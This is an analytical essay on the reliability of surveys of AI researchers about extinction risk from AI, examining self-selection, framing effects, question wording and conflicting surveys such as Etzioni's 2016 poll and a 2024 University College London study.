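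Calculations based on the people known to have declined the survey give similar results. If all 492 who opened it and answered nothing were researchers who saw less than a 5 percent risk, adding them to the sample would reduce the share giving at least 5 percent from 58 percent to 49 percent, and the median would fall just below 5 percent. That is a strong assumption, since most of the 492 probably left before they reached any mention of extinction. AI Impacts takes its 12 replies to suggest that, at most, roughly one in ten of all non-respondents stayed away because they thought the risk negligible. If one in ten did, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share would be 53 percent and the median would still be at least 5 percent. If the true figure were one in six, the proportion among the 12, the share would be just under 50 percent and the median would fall below 5 percent.

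The 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors had already shown that this estimate changes easily. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar but not identical question, and the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2 percent chance.

Self-selection affects the share of worried researchers much less. In the two scenarios about people who declined the survey, the proportion giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance falls from 38 percent to between 32 and 35 percent. It would fall to 10 percent only if worried researchers had been about 5.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else. With an overall response rate of 15 percent, 57 percent of worried researchers would have had to reply, and only 10 percent of the rest. A vaguely worded email is very unlikely to have produced such a large difference, and if it had, a large share of respondents should have had a particular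 interest in the subject.

Without any assumptions about the non-respondents, the survey gives almost no information about the invited researchers as a group. The share who would give at least a 5 percent chance could be anywhere from 9 to 94 percent, and the share who would give at least a 10 percent chance could be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent. The median answer could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, as in any survey where fewer than half of the people invited reply. Nearly every survey of AI researchers has the same problem, including those whose results critics prefer, so a critic who insists on these bounds must also give up the claim that most researchers are unconcerned. lilly based that claim on conversations with two computer science professors, and Grace asked why those would be less biased than the survey.

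The evidence therefore supports part of the objection, because a modest and undetectable amount of self-selection would lower the median to 3 or 2 percent. But even with as much self-selection as the evidence makes plausible, a sizeable minority of researchers would still see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster, though that minority may be closer to a quarter than to two fifths.

### Researchers who never received an invitation

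Critics sometimes include the omission of the ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, in the same complaint. This is coverage error rather than self-selection, because it concerns people who were never invited and so could not choose whether to respond.

Researchers at the ethics conferences may well see less risk of extinction than other AI researchers, since many of them argue that the subject distracts from harm that AI already does. If so, leaving them out would make the estimates too high. Suppose every missing author would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 percent chance. Bringing the median below 5 percent would then take about 3,100 of them added to the 20,066 people AI Impacts invited, or about 13.5 percent of the enlarged list. That is probably more people than publish at FAccT and AIES in a year, and they are unlikely to all answer the same way.

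Leaving out ethics researchers matters more for how people describe the survey than for its numbers. The results represent authors at six large technical venues, not everyone with expertise on AI's effects or the many people who build AI systems in companies and do not publish. AI Impacts compared authors from its old and new technical venues, but has no such comparison for ethics researchers.

### Who becomes an AI researcher

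Narayanan and Kapoor think the selection happens when people enter the field, well before anyone sends out a survey. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that believing AI can change the world is one of the main reasons people become AI researchers, and that they then hear the same message from everyone around them. If a technology is powerful enough to transform the world, it is reasonable to think it might do so for the worse. The whole profession could therefore overestimate the danger.

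The skeptics' argument concerns whether AI researchers' opinions match reality. Even if it is correct, the survey could still accurately report those opinions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points out that career choice could instead push estimates down. People who expect AI to end in catastrophe have a good reason not to spend their careers building it, and those who do build it may be inclined to think its problems soluble. The survey data cannot separate the upward and downward effects, but they offer slight evidence against one part of the argument, that the field keeps reinforcing a belief in AI's terrifying power. If it did, the researchers who had been in it longest should be the most worried, but they are the least worried. Of those with 20 years or more in their field, 48 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared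 with 58 percent of all respondents. Some of this gap may be generational, because people who joined when AI worked badly had less reason to think it would change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who joins could still hold for younger researchers.

### What would settle the matter

Müller and Bostrom worried that the experts who ignored their survey were the doubters, so they picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Eleven came from a conference on the theory of AI and 17 from a list of highly cited authors. Three replied, and all three expected human-level AI sooner than the average of the group they came from. Müller and Bostrom therefore found no support for their worry, but three answers about timing prove very little, and the views of the other 25 remain unknown.

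Higher payments might raise the response rate more than pressure would. lilly proposed inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and offering each $100. At a 30 percent response rate, this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 that lilly estimated AI Impacts had paid respondents in 2023. Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid sample could be a good way to measure the bias. Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. In its later account of the method, AI Impacts still lists paying some respondents much more than $50 as an option.

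If worried researchers answer almost regardless of payment, a large enough payment will mainly bring in less worried ones, so the well-paid group in such an experiment should give lower estimates than the ordinary one. If the estimates stay the same while the response rate doubles or triples, self-selection by opinion cannot have had much effect. A sample of 600 answers would be large enough to tell a true share of 38 percent from one of 23 percent, since the margin of error is about 4 points. The difficulty is getting 600 answers from about 1,000 invitations. If $100 makes no difference, the payment would have to be much higher or the questionnaire much shorter.

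AI Impacts already has data from a small version of this experiment. In the pilot that led it to pay everybody in 2023, it offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and none to another 1,003. It does not appear to have compared the two groups' answers about extinction. Because it later offered payment to the second group too, only replies from the first four days would be usable. There may be only enough of them to detect a large difference, which is what the critics allege.

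## Offhand answers

A critic could say that the survey answers would be worthless even if every invited researcher had replied, because people made them up on the spot. On this view, a researcher who reaches the extinction question has no estimate in mind, types 5 because the question requires a number, and might have typed 1 or 20 on another day.

Dietterich's version is milder. He told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and he wanted funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit properly. He is almost certainly right, because the whole 2023 questionnaire took an estimated 16 minutes, which is too little for a careful risk analysis. But people often hold firm opinions that they have never analysed, so his point doesn't show that respondents had no opinion to report.

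### Non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse called answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. His evidence, published in 1964, came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If they had been changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have matched those from 1958 better than those from 1960, because four years allow more changes of mind than two, but they matched both about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered as though tossing a coin.

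Suppose that 20 of 100 people have fixed opinions and the other 80 toss a coin each time they are asked. About 60 people (the 20 and half of the 80) will give the same answer in any two interviews, however far apart the interviews are. The totals for and against will also hardly change, even though most of the individual answers are random.

Later researchers qualified this view. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can make people with real opinions look inconsistent. In 1992 John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that most people hold a mix of half-formed considerations and answer from whichever ones the question brings to mind. If they are right, changing a question's wording should shift answers in a predictable direction rather than at random.

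Non-attitudes differ from careless answers and from lies, in which a person has one belief and reports another. Some of AI Impacts' respondents were careless or confused. In 2023, about 200 of the 2,752 people who forecast timing said an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues discarded those answers.

Honest uncertainty is hard to distinguish from having no real opinion (a "non-attitude"). A researcher who has considered the arguments and can't decide whether they work may answer 5 percent and give the same figure a year later. Wide disagreement among respondents doesn't show whether they lack real opinions, since people with firm opinions disagree too.

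Converse tested for non-attitudes by asking the same people the same questions again. AI Impacts came close to this in 2022, when it gave people from the 2016 survey their old questions where it could, but Grace and colleagues report no comparison of the two sets of answers. The evidence about non-attitudes in these surveys is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns how much the answers change when the question changes.

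### Dates that depend on the question

The best evidence for the critics is in AI Impacts' own data on timing. In 2023 it asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Yet in the combined forecasts, the chance reached 50 percent by 2047 for tasks and only by 2116 for occupations.

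The two questions also differed slightly in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate probably made full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

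The answer format also affected the estimates. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of the event would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For the question about tasks, the first format produced a 50 percent chance after 17 years, and the second after 34 years.

Those figures come from curves that AI Impacts fitted to the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the numbers respondents typed. The table gives the medians.

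| What respondents estimated | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The typical respondent gave the automation of all tasks a 50 percent chance within 20 years in one format and a 30 percent chance within 20 years in the other. The gap between tasks and occupations is wider. Respondents typically gave tasks a 50 percent chance within 40 years, but occupations only a 10 percent chance within 50. Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as versions of one question and pools the answers, but concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

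The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations exceeded 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, always in the same direction. Random answers would not produce this pattern, which fits Zaller and Feldman's account better than Converse's. Many respondents seem to have worked out a date while reading the question, using whatever it brought to mind.

The medians in the table are also nearly all round numbers. Answers about extinction showed a similar pattern. On the general version of the question, 47 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more and at least half gave 5 percent or less, so at most 3 percent can have chosen anything in between. Rounding is weak evidence of non-attitudes, because people also round considered estimates, as a doctor does when telling a patient "about six months". But it does make the median less precise. If respondents choose among 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and so on,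 a median of 5 is compatible with a typical belief of anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent.

### The "1 in X" experiment

Research on extinction itself shows a much larger framing effect. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimate and debate the chances of various catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent from all causes and 2 percent from AI.

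In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute added examples of unlikely events with their odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before the question and switched the answer format to "1 in X". The median for extinction from all causes fell from 5 percent, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a drop by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues cite a drop of about the same size for extinction from AI, and call it an extreme example of the framing effects they found in their own data.

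The two estimates contradict each other, but the lower one isn't necessarily what respondents believe. Those who had just read about lightning rated human extinction as fifty times less likely than one person's death from a strike, which suggests that they chose a number below those in the examples. Different examples might have led to a different estimate. The most natural reading is that these graduates had no estimate of their own.

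It is unclear which of the two changes lowered the answers. One commenter on the announcement attributed the drop to the examples, while another thought the odds format would have lowered the answers even with hardly any examples. Both agreed that someone should test the changes separately.

It is also unclear whether AI researchers would react the same way. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, because most of them already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed but pointed out that an effect smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be very large. If experts' estimates fell by only four orders of magnitude, 2 percent would become 1 in 500,000.

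AI Impacts replies that the effect is surprising and that, as far as Grace knew in October 2025, researchers had observed it only once. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, but it doesn't justify assuming that AI researchers are immune, given how strongly the format of the question affected the dates they gave.

### Whether 5 percent could mean almost nothing

Grace also disputes the suggestion that respondents write 5 percent when they mean something minuscule. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 percent, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1, and she finds it hard to see why they would enter 5. She accepts that many of the zeros and ones may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them with those fractions would not change the median.

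People with very low estimates do seem to give answers at or near zero. A quarter of the answers to the long-run question in 2022 were zero. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) cites an earlier American poll in which the most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1 percent, though the median was about 15 percent.

The college graduates' answers are a harder test of Grace's argument. If they had really believed that the chance of extinction was about 1 in 15 million, most of them should have entered 0 or 1 when they first answered in percentages, but their median was 5. So either people with tiny estimates do sometimes enter 5 percent, or these people had no estimate to round. Grace's reply addresses rounding but not the charge of non-attitudes, which is that respondents had no estimate in the first place.

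A commenter on the tournament suggested that an answer of 5 percent might not be an estimate at all. Some people want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, so they choose a number that sounds like that. Their choice depends on the format, because 0.1 percent sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, though they are equal. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 may just be a common way of writing "unlikely".

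At least half of the respondents to the general version of the question gave 5 percent or less. If all of them meant a probability close to zero, the true median would also be close to zero.

Grace's other argument is more persuasive because it concerns the respondents above the median. She asks what people who wrote 10 or 50 percent meant, if those who wrote 5 percent really meant less than 1. It would be odd if respondents who entered 50 meant it while those who entered 5 were off by a factor of a thousand or more. And the 47 percent of respondents who gave at least 10 percent can't all have meant zero and given a higher number to be polite. Offhandedness is therefore a stronger objection to the 5 percent median than to the finding that a large minority of researchers see a substantial risk.

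### What stable medians can show

Defenders of the surveys also point out that the medians for all four questions about extinction-level outcomes have been 5 or 10 percent every time AI Impacts asked them. Grace and colleagues call this consistency "robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk.

Stable totals are not enough to show that respondents hold real opinions, because a large group of people with no opinions, like Converse's coin-tossers, will give much the same distribution of answers every time if the question and the pool of respondents stay the same. Stability in each person's answers would be better evidence. AI Impacts could measure some of it, because in 2023 nearly every respondent gave two estimates, one for the long-run outcome and one for a more direct version of the question. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised data online, but they do not report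 in their paper how closely each person's two answers agree.

The totals suggest that the agreement is imperfect. On the long-run question, 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Among those who later got the general version of the question on extinction or disempowerment, 47 percent gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance. So roughly one in eleven or more must have gone from an answer below 10 percent to one of 10 percent or above within a few minutes.

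The long-run question should logically have produced the higher estimates, because it told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and its worst category covers more than extinction. Some respondents may have counted permanent disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad. More probably, the format made the difference, because dividing 100 percent among five outcomes leaves less for each than estimating one outcome on its own.

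All four questions also ask for percentages, a format AI Impacts has never varied. The extinction medians have held up when the description of the risk changed, but they haven't been tested against a change in answer format, which moved the graduates' answers by a factor of 750,000.

Some comparisons suggest that respondents considered their answers. They paid attention to the wording, since 41 percent of those asked about the next hundred years put the risk at 10 percent or more, against 47 percent of those given no time limit. A shorter period should mean a lower risk, and the difference is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 4.6 points. Someone with no idea might have spread their answers evenly over the five long-run outcomes, giving each 20 percent, but the median for the worst outcome was only 5 percent. Respondents also reacted to events. Their forecast for the automation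 of all tasks moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the release of ChatGPT.

Researchers who have spent months on the subject appear to have settled views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal account of the tournament, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, left both specialists and superforecasters roughly where they had started. People with no real opinion ought to be easier to persuade. The AI experts among them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a median of 3 percent, not far from the figure that AI Impacts got in a quarter of an hour. (Superforecasters gave much lower estimates, which matter more for the question of accuracy.)

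This evidence is limited because the tournament attracted people willing to spend months on such questions, while the typical conference author who opened an email from AI Impacts had prepared far less. Tournament participants also answered in percentages, as survey respondents did. One participant later described engaging less than intended and finding it an effort to read others' hastily written notes, so fatigue may partly explain why participants stuck to their answers. At most, the tournament shows that some experts firmly hold estimates of about this size.

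### Estimates from people who had thought more

Only about two in five respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts gave "enough to have one's own views" as an example of "a lot", so most respondents reported thinking less than that, which is close to the definition of a non-attitude. This was only an example, and someone who chose "a moderate amount" may still have had a view. Even so, it is hard to describe the headline median as the field's considered judgment.

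This is a problem for the main defence against self-selection, which is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. Worry is less likely to have drawn these people into the survey, but there is also less reason to treat their answers as judgments. AI Impacts cannot use the same respondents to show both that the 5 percent isn't due to self-selection and that it rests on much thought.

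If critics discard the answers of respondents without views of their own, the median on the extinction questions rises from 5 percent to 9 percent. To reject the higher figure, they would have to argue that the remaining respondents volunteered because they were worried about AI. This is the self-selection objection, which needs its own evidence.

Offhand answers still carry some information. A researcher who was sure that the idea of extinction from AI is nonsense could enter zero without any analysis. Most respondents didn't, including most of those who had hardly considered the matter. That supports Grace's more modest use of the surveys, to show that AI researchers do not share a confident belief that AI is safe. But the answers are too weak a basis for treating 5 percent as a measurement of the risk, or even as a precise measurement of what researchers believe.

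Grace also uses the 9 percent as an argument against the "1 in X" effect. People who think a lot about AI risk must eventually come across other unlikely events and their odds. If such comparisons permanently lowered estimates, the people who had thought most should give the lowest figures, but they give somewhat higher ones. However, frightened researchers may read more about the subject, which would give this group a high median even if the reading had no effect on their estimates or slightly lowered them. Grace and colleagues warn of this themselves when they present the comparison.

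In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field, a researcher on a fellowship in Cambridge, examined the same relationship but measured knowledge instead of thought. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded, or about 10 percent. He asked how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This idea is a central step in many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Only 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

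Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.30, for the belief that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and close to zero, at 0.09, for the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field nevertheless suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

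Field's correlations can't show that, because learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, or worried people may seek out such ideas. Working in AI safety could also explain both the knowledge and the concern. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from Field's own fellowship, and they knew the terms and took the risks seriously. That group could produce much of a correlation this small, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among everyone else.

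One part of Field's survey could have shown the direction of cause and effect. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and measured opinions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor test of the effect of years of thought, which some of AI Impacts' respondents reported.

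## Loaded questions and the surveys set against them

If many researchers form an estimate only while reading the question, whoever writes the question has some influence over the answer. Thomas Dietterich thinks AI Impacts pushes its respondents towards alarm. He liked some of the questions but told Scientific American that the survey focuses on how much people should worry rather than on a careful analysis of the risks. Other critics prefer surveys with different questions, in which researchers seem much less concerned about extinction.

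### Questions that assume machines better than people

Dietterich objects that several questions require respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He says that, given this assumption, people could use almost any result to support alarming conclusions.

He is right that some questions depend on the assumption, including the long-run question about good and bad outcomes and questions about how fast technology would advance once such machines exist. One of the questions about technology comes close to a leading question. Grace and colleagues presented an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, but no argument against it, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was an even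 chance.

The three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment do not include the assumption. A researcher who thinks high-level machine intelligence is impossible could enter zero, or could count disasters caused by weaker AI.

The assumption can make a large difference to a person's answer. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker AI,

chance of disaster = chance that such machines are built × chance of disaster if they are.

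For AI Impacts' long-run question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Someone who sees a 60 percent chance of that, and a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if it happens, believes the overall risk is 6 percent but has to enter 10. Suppose a quarter of respondents thought such machines were impossible but answered like everyone else under the assumption. Without the assumption, they would all have entered zero. The share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance would have dropped from 58 to about 43 percent, and the median would have been below 5 percent.

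The direct questions show no such drop. The general version also had a median of 5 percent, and 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent on it, compared with 38 percent on the long-run question. The answer format also differed, so the comparison can't show that the assumption had no effect. But a critic who discards the long-run question still gets a median of 5 percent from the general version.

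A critic could reply that the direct questions came at the end, after everyone had been told to imagine high-level machine intelligence, and that some people may have kept that assumption when they answered. AI Impacts could test this by giving the direct question first to a random group. It already varies the order in another way, reporting that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example. If an early mention of extinction makes people think it more likely, the other half should have given higher estimates.

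The long-run question is fairly balanced in other respects. Its wording covers both positive and negative impacts, and its options are two good outcomes, two bad ones and a neutral one. The direct questions mention only the disaster. If that one-sidedness caused the whole difference between 38 and 47 percent, the better figure would be 38 percent, which is still more than a third of respondents.

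Dietterich is largely right that almost any result could sound alarming. Respondents were free to enter zero, and a median of zero would have been reassuring, but no other answer could have been, because even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be frightening if accurate. The headlines in January 2024 reported a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, although most of the same respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

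Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask about it. A survey probably can't do that without mentioning the risk.

### The missing mechanism

Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, complained that the survey never specifies how AI would cause extinction. He also found it unclear what the imagined AI could do and when it would exist.

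This is mostly true of the general version, which mentions only "future AI advances". The long-run question defines what the machines can do but sets no date, while the hundred-year version has a time limit but no definition of the machines. The loss-of-control version comes closest to a mechanism because it names a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, but it doesn't specify how this would lead to extinction.

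The loss-of-control version had the highest median of the three, 10 percent, so naming that cause did not make respondents more sceptical. People often judge a specific story more likely than a broader event that includes it, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented in the early 1980s. A more detailed scenario might therefore have raised the estimates further, and it would have measured only part of the risk.

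Van Erven's complaint is more convincing as a doubt about whether respondents have a good basis for their answers. An insurer can estimate a customer's chance of dying before 70 without naming a disease, but only because it has records of many earlier deaths. A researcher with no records and no mechanism in mind has little to reason from. AI Impacts tested its questions by having trial respondents think aloud as they answered, which works well for finding questions that people misread, but less well for finding ones they understand and have no good way to answer.

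### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts concedes that the outcome in the direct questions, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", is ambiguous. It included disempowerment to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. A researcher who puts extinction at 1 percent and such disempowerment at 4 percent therefore gives the same answer as one who puts extinction at 5 percent and disempowerment at zero.

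AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total, because in its experience AI researchers often express more concern about other problems. It also warns that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind, so shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

Disempowerment is the vaguer of the two words. "Similarly permanent and severe" is meant to exclude mild cases, but respondents had to decide what is as severe as extinction. If people gradually handed most decisions to machines and lived comfortably but could not take those decisions back, researchers would disagree about whether this was disempowerment or progress. O'Donovan and colleagues used the same word in their own survey to label worries about losing human agency or meaning to automation, which need not involve a catastrophe.

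In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the AI experts' median of 3 percent was for extinction alone. This suggests that extinction could account for a good part of AI Impacts' 5 percent, although the tournament's experts were different people forecasting over a shorter period. AI Impacts could check this by asking some respondents for separate probabilities of extinction and disempowerment.

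The ambiguity is a good reason to object to headlines about AI wiping out humanity. It is much weaker evidence that researchers are unworried, because most people would also consider a permanent and severe loss of human control a catastrophe.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Critics have cited other surveys against estimates of AI risk since at least 2016. That year Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote to 193 distinguished researchers whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had named fellows. He wanted to check the results of Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, so he asked when they expected superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

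AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 percent:

| When superintelligence will arrive | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni concluded that most experts did not see AI as much of a threat. He could count the 92.5 percent who gave one of the last two answers as agreeing with him because he regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

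Political scientist Allan Dafoe and computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, was one of the fellows Etzioni had polled. He had answered "more than 25 years", which by Etzioni's reasoning meant that he did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. Dafoe and Russell asked why anyone should ignore a catastrophic risk just because most experts think it is more than 25 years away. They added that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

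That headline would also have stretched the data, because a fellow who thought superintelligence might just be possible in 500 years had no better option than "more than 25 years". Dafoe was not neutral either, since AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists him among the collaborators on its first survey. But he and Russell were right about the main point. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, and the answers don't show whether the fellows thought it would be dangerous.

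AI Impacts' survey from the same year shows that people can expect advanced AI to be far off and still see a risk. Its respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance by 2061, 45 years away, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. Many of them would presumably have told Etzioni "more than 25 years" as well. His response rate was more than twice that of AI Impacts' later surveys, but he asked about timing, so his results don't measure how much risk researchers see.

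The poll does support Dietterich's remark that some researchers reject the assumption behind the long-run question, since a quarter of the fellows answered "never".

### What researchers worry about most

A larger and more recent challenge comes from O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, who wanted to know whether public debate about AI reflects researchers' opinions. When their first results appeared, Tech Brew (2025) quoted their complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views.

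There is no register of AI researchers, so the London team took names from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing posted between January 2020 and February 2024. These had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed about 60 percent of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

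These respondents include scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. They worked in 92 countries, and 77 percent were at universities or research organisations. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. They are a broader group than the AI Impacts respondents, who had all published at one of a few leading venues.

The researchers surveyed were optimistic overall. Most of them (87 percent) thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In a British survey of the general public, the figures were 57 and 28 percent.

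The team also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents wrote something. After an experiment with automatic sorting failed, a researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted categories. The team refined these and sorted all the answers by hand, giving each up to three categories. The table shows the four most common categories and those closest to the subject of AI Impacts' extinction questions.

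| Category | Share of answers | What the team put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Lost work and fewer opportunities |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
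| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning |

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, calls the result a "clear corrective" to media hype about existential risk. Existential risk did not make the top ten, and she writes that researchers' concerns were far more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests. But she adds that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values.

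The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The last five categories in the table add up to 12 percent, which would put them ahead of malicious use if combined. The true share is lower, because some answers fell into more than one of these categories, and not all of them concern catastrophe. Other concerns also make up a larger share when combined. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, most researchers' main worry was not extinction or loss of control.

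The categories also describe the subject of an answer, not how severe the respondent thought the harm could be. Malicious use includes both researchers who fear that terrorists will use AI to create a pandemic and those who fear fake invoices. Karanam notes that few people who mentioned misuse gave specific examples, so the data can't show how many had a catastrophe in mind. At least one respondent in that category explicitly dismissed the idea of a superintelligent AI going rogue.

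Sorting answers by hand also involves judgment, as Karanam acknowledges. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often a second person would have chosen the same categories. A few mistakes could change the size of a category that holds about 126 of 3,718 answers, but not enough to make it the most common worry.

### How 3 percent and 5 percent can both be true

The 3 percent and AI Impacts' 5 percent are answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other.

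| Number of researchers | Chance they give extinction | What worries them most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | Extinction |
| 37 | 10% | Malicious use or misinformation |
| 20 | 5% | Jobs |
| 40 | 0 or 1% | Bias, privacy or hype |

Only 3 percent of the researchers worry most about extinction. Their median estimate of its probability is 5 percent, since the researchers ranked 41st to 60th, from lowest estimate to highest, all give that figure. Forty percent give extinction at least a 10 percent chance, including 37 people who did not mention it when asked about their greatest worry.

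One of those 37 might be almost certain that AI-generated lies will damage the next few elections and also think there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction at some unknown date. She could name the elections and still be sincere about her extinction estimate, because people often worry more about a likely problem next year than about a less likely disaster decades away, even when the disaster would be far worse.

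The 3 percent doesn't support AI Impacts' median either, because the share of people who name extinction as their main worry gives almost no information about the typical estimate of its probability. With the same 3 percent most worried about extinction, the median would be zero if the other 97 researchers in the example all put the probability at zero, and 30 percent if they all put it at 30 percent.

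The two kinds of question can produce very different results. In the London team's survey, 8.8 percent of answers to the open question mentioned misinformation, while 86 percent of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 4.5 percent of the London answers mentioned bias, and 1.3 percent mentioned environmental harm. The low figure for bias doesn't show that more than 95 percent of AI researchers are untroubled by it, and for the same reason, the 3 percent figure doesn't show that researchers fail to take extinction seriously.

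The finding that 87 percent see benefits as equal to or greater than risks is also compatible with the 5 percent figure. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and make people richer can think the benefits greater while still giving catastrophe at least a 5 percent chance, as nearly half of the optimists in AI Impacts' 2023 survey did. The survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues also suggests that the two views are compatible. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group in that survey, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public.

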